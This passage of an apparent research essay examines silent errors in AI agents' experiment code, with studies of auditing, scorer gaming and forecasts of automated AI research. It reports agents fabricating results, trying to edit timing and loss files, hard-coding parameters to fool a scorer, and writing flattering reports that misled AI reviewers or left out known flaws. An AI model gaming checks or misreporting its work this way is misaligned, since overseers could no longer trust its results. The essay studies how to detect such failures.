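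None of these studies gives a separate rate for accidental coding mistakes that change the result. The AutoSOTA audit found 17 cases of leakage or substantially different code, in at most 18% of the repositories. Some of these may have been deliberate changes. Leakage alone affected at most 7%. In *RECLAIM*, unchecked code and wrong measurements account for 25% of all runs, but that figure includes cases where the paper was unclear.

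A reasonable guess is that 5% to 25% of the experiments agents run alone contain such a mistake, though the true rate could fall outside this range, especially for difficult training code. It should be lower when a researcher follows the work closely. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide which results to trust.

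Even a rate in the middle of this range could cause a lot of trouble. Suppose 20% of experiments contain a mistake, and half of those mistakes make a useless idea look good. The false alarm rate would rise by about 10 percentage points, the same increase as in the earlier example, where most apparent discoveries were spurious. Half may be too high, though, because a bug in a new method often makes it perform worse, as in the run that reached 40.82%.

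### Whether stronger models make fewer silent errors

Stronger agents make fewer of these mistakes overall, but not fewer of every kind. In *RECLAIM*, the two weaker agents were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and the two stronger were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. The number of runs with unchecked code fell from 43 for the weaker pair to 20 for the stronger pair. Measuring the wrong model, data or scale did not become less common, with 17 cases for the weaker pair and 21 for the stronger.

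Together, these two problems fell by about a third, from 60 runs to 41. Runs without a valid number fell much more, from 50 to 18. So the weaker agents had 1.2 probable silent errors for every failure a researcher would easily notice, while the stronger agents had 2.3. A researcher who switched to a stronger agent would get more correct results, but visible failures would become a worse guide to how often the agent goes wrong.

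One reason may be that agents get plenty of feedback about crashes. A missing package produces an error message, and the agent can keep trying until the message disappears. But if it loads the wrong trained model, it gets no signal that anything is wrong. Stronger agents might still learn to check their code against known results more often, and the fall in unchecked code suggests they already do.

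This comparison is between weaker and stronger models from 2026, so it doesn't directly measure progress over time. Each agent made only one attempt per paper, and a difference of four runs, like the one in wrong measurements, could easily be due to chance. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost.

Other evidence of improvement is also indirect. In *FIRE-Bench*, replacing the older o4-mini with GPT-5 in the same agent software raised the average score from 31.9 to 37.9. Salunkhe and colleagues also report that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, in which an agent reruns released code that is known to work. But the AutoSOTA audit showed that an agent can rerun code successfully without noticing that the code is wrong.

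The software around the model matters too. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% on *PRBench* in OpenAI's Codex and 28.5% in another program, OpenCode. The agents that produced the range from 5% to 77% in the study by Zhang and colleagues were all available at about the same time, so a company could reduce fabrication considerably by switching agents, without waiting for new models. It's less clear how much switching would reduce honest mistakes, since the study wasn't designed to find them.

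The newest Claude and GPT models that did the research in these studies were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are several versions older than some of the models in BOBA-Bench. The error rates in these studies are therefore probably higher than those of the best agents in late 2026. How much higher is uncertain, particularly for silent errors, which seem to decline more slowly than visible failures.

### How people compare

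These studies provide no human baseline for the rate of silent errors, because none of them had people do the same tasks under the same conditions or applied the same audit to human-written code. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' papers with 200 human submissions to a leading conference, but an AI reviewer scored the human submissions from the text alone, and nobody checked whether they matched their code.

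Human replication attempts give a loose comparison. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers, or 64%, without using the original code. The agents in *RECLAIM* managed 10% when no code was available. The gap suggests that experienced people were still better at this, but the papers and the standards for success were different, and the human effort went on for a long time, while each agent had one attempt. More than a third of the human attempts also failed, which is a reason not to assume that human research code is usually right.

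Physicists reproduced all 30 results in *PRBench*, but the benchmark included only papers that they could reproduce. The 30 reproductions therefore show that the tasks are possible, but not that a physicist would usually get them right the first time.

The silent errors in human-written training code show that people make such mistakes too, but not how often. This matters for the research speedup, which depends on the difference between the two error rates. Suppose agents let a team run 10 times as many experiments. If 20% are wrong whether people or agents run them, the team also gets 10 times as many correct results. If people get only 5% wrong and agents 20%, the increase in correct results is

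10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 8.4

That is still a large improvement, but the calculation assumes that the team can tell which results are correct. If people ran 100 experiments, five would be wrong, and if agents ran 1,000, 200 would be wrong, so someone would have to find 40 times as many mistakes.

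## Whether metrics, iteration and review catch the errors

Silent errors slow research only if they go unnoticed, and nobody has to read the code of 1,000 experiments to find 200 mistakes if an easier check exposes them. A trusted score can show that a change didn't help, later work can contradict an earlier result, and a reviewer can spot a fault before anyone relies on the result.

### Work that agents can check for themselves

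*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes the best case for relying on scores. Greenblatt gave agents two software engineering (SWE) projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, then mostly left the agents alone, apart from a few reminders. They did what looks like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program rivals a large commercial product in some respects, though it has bugs and lacks some features. The code quality was low, but Greenblatt thinks methods he has developed since would have made it mostly acceptable.

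The agents managed this because they could measure their progress. An agent first builds a set of tests or benchmarks, then repeatedly changes the program, runs the tests and sees what still fails. A bad decision wastes some time but seldom ruins the project, because the next test run exposes it. The tests themselves may be wrong, so Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write them, or improving them as the work goes on.

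It matters a lot whether the agent can check its own work. Some tasks have a grader that an AI company can use in training but the agent can't use while it works. Greenblatt thinks agents do much worse on these tasks than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Months of progress on low-quality code is good evidence that maintainability matters little to agents, at least over that period. But people who worry about silent errors would have predicted the same result, because the tests exposed most of the errors. The two views differ more on research without such tests, and Greenblatt thinks most AI research lacks them.

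| Work | Easy to verify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment or model design from a precise description | Yes | The agent can compare it, at small scale, with a slow version that is known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tests can cover most of what the tool should do |
| Trying out prompts, or the software around a model | Yes, given a good benchmark | Each attempt is cheap to score |
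| Building environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Doubtful | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Mostly no | Checking takes expensive runs, and some changes affect what the model learns |
| Most research on new ideas | No | Evaluation is expensive, or the work needs judgment |

Greenblatt also has doubts about collecting and processing data.

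Much of the work in the top two rows is shared infrastructure, where code debt would do the most harm. Experiment code for a new idea is usually in the bottom row, where code debt does little harm but agents have no oracle. Poor maintainability and silent errors therefore mostly affect different code.

Having a good metric doesn't give agents good ideas, either. Greenblatt also gave his agents an easy-to-verify AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimized heavily. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a bit over a week, and spent most of their effort on small adjustments.

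### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen text as fast as possible, using eight GPUs. METR (2026) examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, a period in which the training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes. One record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models later adopted. The contest works without anyone judging the quality of the winning code, because others can run it and time it.

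Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be real improvements of shallow or moderate depth, much like many recent human ones. The records leave out failed attempts, so they can't show how often agents get things wrong.

One of the four agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting called window_size. People had missed this for months. The training times were genuine, so the bug didn't show up in the score. But anyone who had changed the setting, seen no effect and concluded that window size doesn't matter would have been wrong.

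In July 2026, METR ran six models on the speedrun itself, spending up to $10,000 on each run. The agents' best scores overstated their progress because training times vary by chance. When METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 still showed an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 still showed about 1%.

METR also needed several rounds of work to make the score trustworthy, because agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task. METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit, and added a check that the model starts out untrained.

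Even then, the contest's maintainer would have merged only about 70% of the agents' ideas, and those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This makes the run faster, but it is so closely fitted to one target that it would probably be useless elsewhere. Researchers usually want a method that works on other models, and the score doesn't measure whether it does.

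An overall score can also improve while something important gets worse. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) calls this an inversion. For example, a change might raise a model's average accuracy by two points but ruin its answers in one language. An agent that sees only the average will keep the change.

### Optimizing against a flawed score

Repeated testing corrects many of an agent's mistakes, but not mistakes in the test itself. It can even increase the damage from a flawed test, because an agent that tries many changes and keeps the highest-scoring one is also selecting for changes that exploit flaws in the scoring.

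Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a bug that inflates the score by more than any honest improvement could. If the agent tries *n* changes and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a bug is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each change an agent tries has an independent 2% chance of containing a bug that inflates its score above that of every correct change, and the search keeps the highest scorer, the chance of keeping a buggy change is 2% after one attempt, 18% after 10, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. The risk rises because the agent makes more attempts, even though its code gets no worse. These numbers are invented, and a bug that inflated the score only slightly would be selected less often, but a bug that is rare in individual changes can still be likely to determine the result of a long search.

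Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe the same danger in automated machine-learning research, where implementation bugs can inflate the scores that guide the search. Their agent, built at Meta, never calculates its own score or sees the answers to the scoring questions. The final solution is chosen using separate data that plays no part in the search. With these precautions, the agent kept improving as it searched for longer, and its average rank on 30 machine-learning competitions rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that much of what earlier researchers had taken for overfitting was noise in the evaluation.

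Even when the scoring code is correct, a search can select changes that scored well by luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

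Testing on new questions exposes a result that won by luck, but it doesn't catch a flaw that affects the new questions too. For example, a scoring program that leaves out unreadable answers will do so on any set of questions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives a related example in which agents found shortcuts, such as favoring the most frequent answer to math problems, that also scored well on held-out test data.

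The argument that later experiments correct earlier mistakes is strongest when the later experiments measure success differently. More rounds with the same scoring program only give the agent more chances to exploit the program's faults.

### An audit that worked and a score that ran backwards

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) is a useful case because it reports a research agent's failures in detail. Ganesan built the agent for problems whose answers a program can check, and ran it on more than a dozen of them in October 2026. In its autonomous mode, one agent chooses an open problem and writes a program to score solutions. A second agent looks for faults in the task, others search for solutions, and another checks the best solution without seeing the scoring program.

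In the first autonomous run, the task was to find the largest set of 16-bit strings that a receiver can still tell apart after any two bits go missing. The agent that chose the problem gave the record as 215 strings, but the auditing agent found a set of 223 on a public leaderboard, downloaded it and confirmed that it was valid. Ganesan writes that without the audit, the search would have rediscovered a public solution and claimed a new record. After the correction, the search only tied the record. The scoring program was correct, so testing the code would not have caught the error.

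The checks failed in the second run. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that set up the task wrote the scoring range backwards, so a poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The automatic validation checked that solutions had the right number of comparisons, but not that better solutions scored higher. The auditing agent assumed the range was the right way round. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two numbers were inconsistent but didn't work out why.

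No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no harm. If one had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task but caught it before the search began.

Agents also exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add 10-digit numbers. An agent cut the parameter count from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from scoring flaws that Ganesan later fixed. Although such gaming isn't a code quality problem, a search also favors solutions that score well because of an accidental scoring bug.

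Ganesan found that hidden data and tests of the scorer itself did more to stop the gaming than better instructions to the agents. In a search for planets in telescope data, the final scorer accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates and none of 80 made-up ones. Reading the agents' notes also helped, because in two of the four cases the agents had openly described the loophole there before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

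### Automated code review

Anthropic has a Claude model review proposed changes to its code before they merge. Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That is a worthwhile improvement, since skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the model wrongly flags good code. The figure also covers only product bugs serious enough for someone to notice, and silent errors in experiments may be harder to spot.

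Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested automated review on something closer to silent errors. A Claude model wrote short programs, and Dong selected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A GPT model then reviewed them. It caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% across eight readings, but over those eight it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

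If a team had 100 experiments, 20 of them wrong, a reviewer with those rates would flag six of the wrong experiments and about 13 of the 80 correct ones. The team would have to look into 19 warnings, two thirds of them false alarms, and would still miss 14 wrong experiments. The error rate among the unflagged experiments would be 17%, compared with 20% before review. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because Dong included only faults that had survived a round of testing. BOBA-Bench's reviewers, who did little better than guessing, had a similarly hard job.

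In a separate comparison, telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56, though it may also have increased false alarms. Of 57 faults that reviewers from three model families all missed, two AI raters judged that 44 concerned something the task description had left open. Experiments depend on many intentions that nobody writes down, and a reviewer can't easily notice when code departs from them.

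Simple programs can do some of this work more reliably than a model. In another of Dong's studies, an automatic check that every reported number matched its source caught all 49 inconsistent reports. The check caught none of the 25 reports in which the same wrong number also appeared in the log and the results file. The model reviewer caught 23 of those, usually by working out the right answer from the code. That code was short, and the model did much worse when it had to compare many rows of data. It caught none of the 20 datasets in which Dong shuffled the target values so that they no longer matched their inputs, a mistake that also occurs in real training code.

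*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that AI auditors were close to chance at detecting faults in automated research from the paper alone, but considerably more accurate when they also had the code and logs. AI reviewers may also check material that human reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a problem that could invalidate the paper's core data.

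Agents can also mislead their reviewers. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Greenblatt reports that flattering write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody told them what kind to look for. In one project, agents wrote multi-step reasoning questions that gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When Greenblatt asked to see some examples, the AI showed them without mentioning the problem, but it pointed the problem out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

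### Cheap checks and what they miss

Researchers can also design checks for the mistakes they expect.

| Check | What it can expose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code on a small case with a known answer | Scoring mistakes and broken baselines | Cases nobody thought to include, and faults that appear only at full scale |
| Feed the scorer results that should fail | A scorer that is too lenient | A scorer that rejects good results |
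| Use fresh data for the final score | Lucky winners | Bugs and shortcuts that affect the fresh data too |
| Remove one component and rerun (an ablation) | Components that do nothing or get undeserved credit | Faults that every version shares |
| Have someone else rewrite the experiment from its description | Slips in one version | Misunderstandings that both versions share |
| Trace every reported number to its source | Reports that contradict the results | Results that are wrong from the start |
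| Ask another model to read the code and logs | Some bugs and unfair comparisons | Anything the description left open |

A known-answer run would catch the scoring program that leaves out unreadable answers. A researcher could give it 10 made-up answers, of which six are right, two are wrong and two are unreadable. The correct score is 60%, but the faulty program divides six by eight and returns 75%. This test takes about a minute, but it catches the error only if the researcher thinks to include unreadable answers, because the faulty program scores a fully readable set correctly.

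An ablation might have exposed the ignored setting in the speedrun. It would also help with the AutoSOTA report that credited an improvement to a technique missing from the code, because an agent asked to disable the technique would find that it wasn't there.

A poor result helps catch an error only if someone acts on it. The *RECLAIM* agent carried on even though its baseline fell well short of the published accuracy, which was a warning that something might be wrong.

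### Whether agents make checking almost free

People less worried about silent errors can reply that a researcher no longer has to do these checks by hand. An agent can write a second implementation overnight or run a dozen known-answer tests before anyone looks at the result. The Infinity Machine's first autonomous run supports this view. Its two audits and independent check cost $2.09 of the $9.86 total and prevented a false discovery.

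This is a strong reply where experiments are cheap, but many aren't. In most of METR's speedrun attempts, running experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost, although METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed to. Free labor does little to reduce that cost. If a team is already using all its computing power, running every experiment twice halves the number of ideas it can test.

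The team can avoid most of that extra work by repeating only the experiments that seem to succeed, which is worthwhile for most small experiments. In the earlier example with a 15% false alarm rate, rewriting and rerunning only the 21.5 apparent wins would take about 22% more computing power and cut the share of wins that are spurious from 63% to 24%.

But the team would still lose good ideas that a bug had made look useless. Testing the code on problems with known answers before the experiment starts protects better against that, since it doesn't depend on how the experiment's result turns out.

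Checking is hardest for the largest training runs, which a company can't repeat just to be sure. METR notes that testing a new training method on a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computing power. Companies try such methods on small models first, which catches many mistakes, but not those that appear only when a model is split across hundreds of GPUs.

The 24% figure also holds only if the two versions' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the second agent misreads the description in the same way and so repeats three of the nine false alarms that came from bugs, while the other 10.5 false alarms recur at the usual 15% rate. About 4.6 false alarms then remain alongside 6.4 real improvements, and the spurious share rises to 42%.

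A model from another company may miss different errors. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three model families, they caught 48.2% of the faulty programs, compared with 30.0% for eight readings by one model. Some of that gain comes from having more readings, and the pooled readings also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. A person would still have to decide whether many of these warnings were right, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code that Claude writes.

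## How forecasts of automated research coding count the two problems

By April 2025, forecasters had quantified something close to each problem. That month the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does research engineering 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

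### A benchmark plus gaps

The method Lifland trusts more starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, such as making GPU code run faster or training GPT-2 to answer questions. A program scores each solution. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in the best scores until it reached roughly what they thought the best human could do in eight hours, which gave a date in 2026.

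An agent that reaches that score still can't do an engineer's job. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code, and the agent can check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed the remaining differences from real work and estimated how many months it would take to close each one at the 2024 pace of progress. Their simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up its own development. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same method.

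| Gap between RE-Bench and real work (median, months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The forecasters roughly agreed on when agents would master RE-Bench, so their dispute was about the gaps. FutureSearch's median gaps add up to about 75 months, compared with an average of 38 for Lifland and Jurkovic, though medians of skewed distributions don't add exactly. Large codebases and missing feedback account for about 22 of the 37 extra months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the same point about forecasters in general, that someone who thinks benchmarks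 are a poor guide to real work can expect late automation without expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

After allowing for factors outside the model, Jurkovic's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called missing feedback "our biggest crux". FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months for it, while the AI Futures forecasters' estimates averaged 4.5 months.

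### Where the estimates came from

To cross the large-codebase gap, an agent has to change more than 20,000 lines in files totaling over 500,000 lines. Lifland treated this as roughly two doublings in task size, or six months of progress, then halved that estimate because nothing else about the task gets harder. Schwarz thought large changes were different in kind from small ones, so the trend in small changes was little help in predicting large ones. If agents needed artificial examples of good large changes to learn from, producing them could also take a long time.

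The low estimates for missing feedback look optimistic even by the forecasters' own reasoning. Jurkovic noted that letting an agent make several attempts and keep the highest-scoring one improved RE-Bench results by as much as 4 to 8 months of progress would. He guessed that this was a third of the total benefit of feedback, which would then be 12 to 24 months. He also guessed that agents would have closed half of that gap by the time they could handle huge codebases, leaving 6 to 12 months. He found that agents' success on METR's messier tasks lagged their success on tidier ones by 7 to 15 months. But he settled on a median of 3 months, with a range of 0.5 to 18, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work.

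Lifland admitted to being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI progressed on easily checked tasks and by how little that progress changed real work. Schwarz agreed, and argued that if a task takes a person six months, collecting the data to train an AI on it, or checking the AI's output, may take about as long. FutureSearch also pointed out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. Agents that rely so heavily on a score could perform much worse on tasks that don't provide one.

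### How well the gaps match the two problems

The large-codebase gap corresponds only loosely to maintainability. It depends on the amount of code, not on how tidy it is or who wrote it, so an agent could cross the gap by working in a well-kept human codebase, even if the code it added was untidy. The milestone provides clear instructions and unit tests, and no maintainer has to accept the result. Some of the difficulty caused by untidy code probably belongs under "longer tasks" instead, because an agent on a month-long project mostly builds on its own work.

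The missing feedback milestone is closer to the silent error problem, since an agent with no tests and no score has nothing to check its work against. But this milestone also replaces the clear instructions with a vague description, so the agent has to work out what somebody wants. It mostly concerns software that someone could have written tests for, so even FutureSearch's forecast of 18.3 months may not cover experiments whose right answer nobody knows.

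### Easy-to-verify tasks pulled ahead

In April 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave estimates that bear on the size of the feedback gap. He estimated that agents' time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer, and he thinks well over 100 times is plausible. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly.

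METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error. By Greenblatt's ratios, the same model could do easy-to-verify tasks that take a person 240 hours, or six working weeks, but typical tasks inside an AI company only if they take a person no more than 4 to 6 hours.

These are one researcher's rough judgments, though others have noticed the same split. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. She expected them to reach 100 hours on METR's kind of task only by the end of 2026. A month earlier, she had guessed that their horizon on METR's kind of task would be 24 hours by then.

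A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. That is much closer to FutureSearch's 18.3 months than to 4.5. The comparison is crude, because METR's tasks include some feedback and the easy-to-verify ones also need less originality. Still, it suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry more about missing feedback than about large codebases.

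That doesn't make FutureSearch's late date right. The ratio grew more than Greenblatt expected because agents did better than he expected on easy tasks, not because they did worse on hard ones. He nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a bit under 30%.

### What a discount does to an exponential forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks poor quality makes agents' usable time horizon a fixed fraction of the measured one. In late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt did this by multiplying METR's figure by 0.5 to estimate the horizon on internal engineering tasks. If the horizon is growing exponentially, halving it delays any milestone by one doubling time. For other reductions,

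delay = doubling time × log₂(reduction factor)

| Reason for the reduction | Reduction factor | Delay with a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tasks, Greenblatt's 2025 estimate | 2 | 4 months |
| Internal tasks, upper end of his 2026 estimate | 3 | 6 months |
| Maintainers judge the code instead of tests (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6.25 | 11 months |
| Lifland's 2025 allowance for real work | 20 | 17 months |

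The third row uses METR's merge study, in which the horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8 minutes. The last row comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method, which has no separate gaps. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, and raised this to 10 years on METR's tasks to allow for the differences between those tasks and real work. He raised it partly because METR's human testers are not the best engineers working with strong incentives.

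So even a large fixed discount delays automation by only a year or two. A discount that grows with task length causes a longer delay because it slows the growth of the usable horizon. Suppose the measured horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months, while the usable horizon starts at 5 hours.

| | Time to reach 160 hours | Time to reach 2,560 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 16 months | 32 months |
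| Usable horizon, always half as long | 20 months | 36 months |
| Usable horizon, doubling every six months | 30 months | 54 months |

With the fixed discount, the delay is four months for either milestone. With the slower growth it is 14 months for tasks of about a working month and 22 months for tasks of a bit over a working year.

Silent errors could plausibly cause this slower growth. If an agent makes, on average, one unnoticed mistake that ruins the result per 100 hours' worth of human work, its chance of finishing a task of *n* hours without one is about e^(−*n*/100), which falls to half at 69 hours. Its work on longer tasks would usually be wrong, even if it could complete them by METR's measure. For the usable horizon to keep pace with METR's measure, the rate of unnoticed mistakes would have to halve every four months.

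Evidence on whether the discount grows is limited and mixed. In *RECLAIM*, probable silent errors fell much less than visible failures between the weaker and stronger agents, which suggests a growing discount. Greenblatt's impression that the gap on internal tasks isn't growing rapidly suggests a fixed discount. For maintainability, a fixed discount seems more likely, since the penalty for building on verified agent code was small in BOBA-Bench and didn't grow consistently over 20 requests.

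Forecasts are very sensitive to assumptions about growth. The AI Futures Project's newer model has a setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this setting could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. None of the fixed discounts in the table above shifts the date by nearly as much.

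### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier model for AI 2027 had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. Its new milestone was the "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

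AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new models kept to the fast recent trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the formula above, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. Neither forecaster gave code quality or undetected errors as a reason for the changes.

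When Greenblatt shortened his forecast, he counted something close to both problems as evidence against shortening it. He thinks agents have poor "taste" and judgment, and that these improve substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. In his view, poor taste is a major cause of low code quality even when the task is well specified. It was also the biggest obstacle in his attempts to automate small safety research projects, where agents judged work to be good when it wasn't. He thought fast progress in pretraining might soon reduce the problem.

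In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved most of their weight from time horizons to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. One weakness of time horizons, they wrote, was that nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, so the extra part has to grow from 1 to 19:

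5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date around May 2028. If the real uplift was only 1.5, the date would be five months later.

Uplift reflects messy code better than silent errors. If an engineer loses an afternoon to a tangled function, the AI has saved less time, so uplift is lower. But if the code gives a wrong result and nobody notices, the engineer seems to have finished early, which raises the measured uplift.

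Uplift in real work also lagged far behind progress on benchmarks. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the AI Futures Project estimated uplift at only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point. The project also estimated that events overall were moving 65% as fast as in the scenario, but that figure came mainly from benchmarks and data center construction. By August the overall figure was 70% to 90%. The project said uplift still lagged partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

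The August update has the clearest mention of a problem like silent errors. Brendan Halstead thought that "epistemics and alignment", presumably whether agents reason soundly and do what people intend, could become the bottleneck for an automated coder. He noted that past uplift already reflects such failings, but if coding needs both trustworthiness and technical skill, and trustworthiness improves more slowly, the trend could flatten, which is another case of the growing discount. For this and several other reasons, he put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%. The group's dates still moved slightly earlier overall.

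The forecasts moved much further in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone goes beyond coding, since a company that reached it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster AI progress at Anthropic had become. The simpler models in the November update extrapolate broad measures such as self-reported uplift and the share of research tasks that AI does, so code debt and silent errors affect those models' forecasts only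 as far as they already show up in the measures.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolated similarly fast progress from METR's findings, but some people think forecasters are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds it plausible that fuzzy tasks will hold AI back, though he says he hasn't thought about this enough to argue for it. He suggests they might slow progress from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field, which would not delay the automation of research coding.

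## Which view fits the measured research speedups

AI companies now publish figures on how much code their staff produce with AI and, less often, on how much faster their research goes. If poor maintainability were the only problem with agents' code, research output should at first rise nearly as fast as the amount of code, because researchers drop most experiment code before anyone has to edit it. Poor maintainability would slow research later, as changes to shared infrastructure took longer and longer.

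If silent errors are the main problem, the output of valid results should lag far behind the output of code from the start, in one-day scripts as well as shared libraries.

These predictions are hard to test because nobody counts valid results. Companies count lines of code and finished tasks, or ask people how much they got done. Like the coding uplift in forecasts, these measures miss unnoticed errors. Such errors make real progress fall short of reported output, without creating a gap between code and reported output.

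### Code, output and progress at AI companies

Anthropic's engineers merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 they were merging eight times as much, and the company's October 2026 securities filing reported over 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter.

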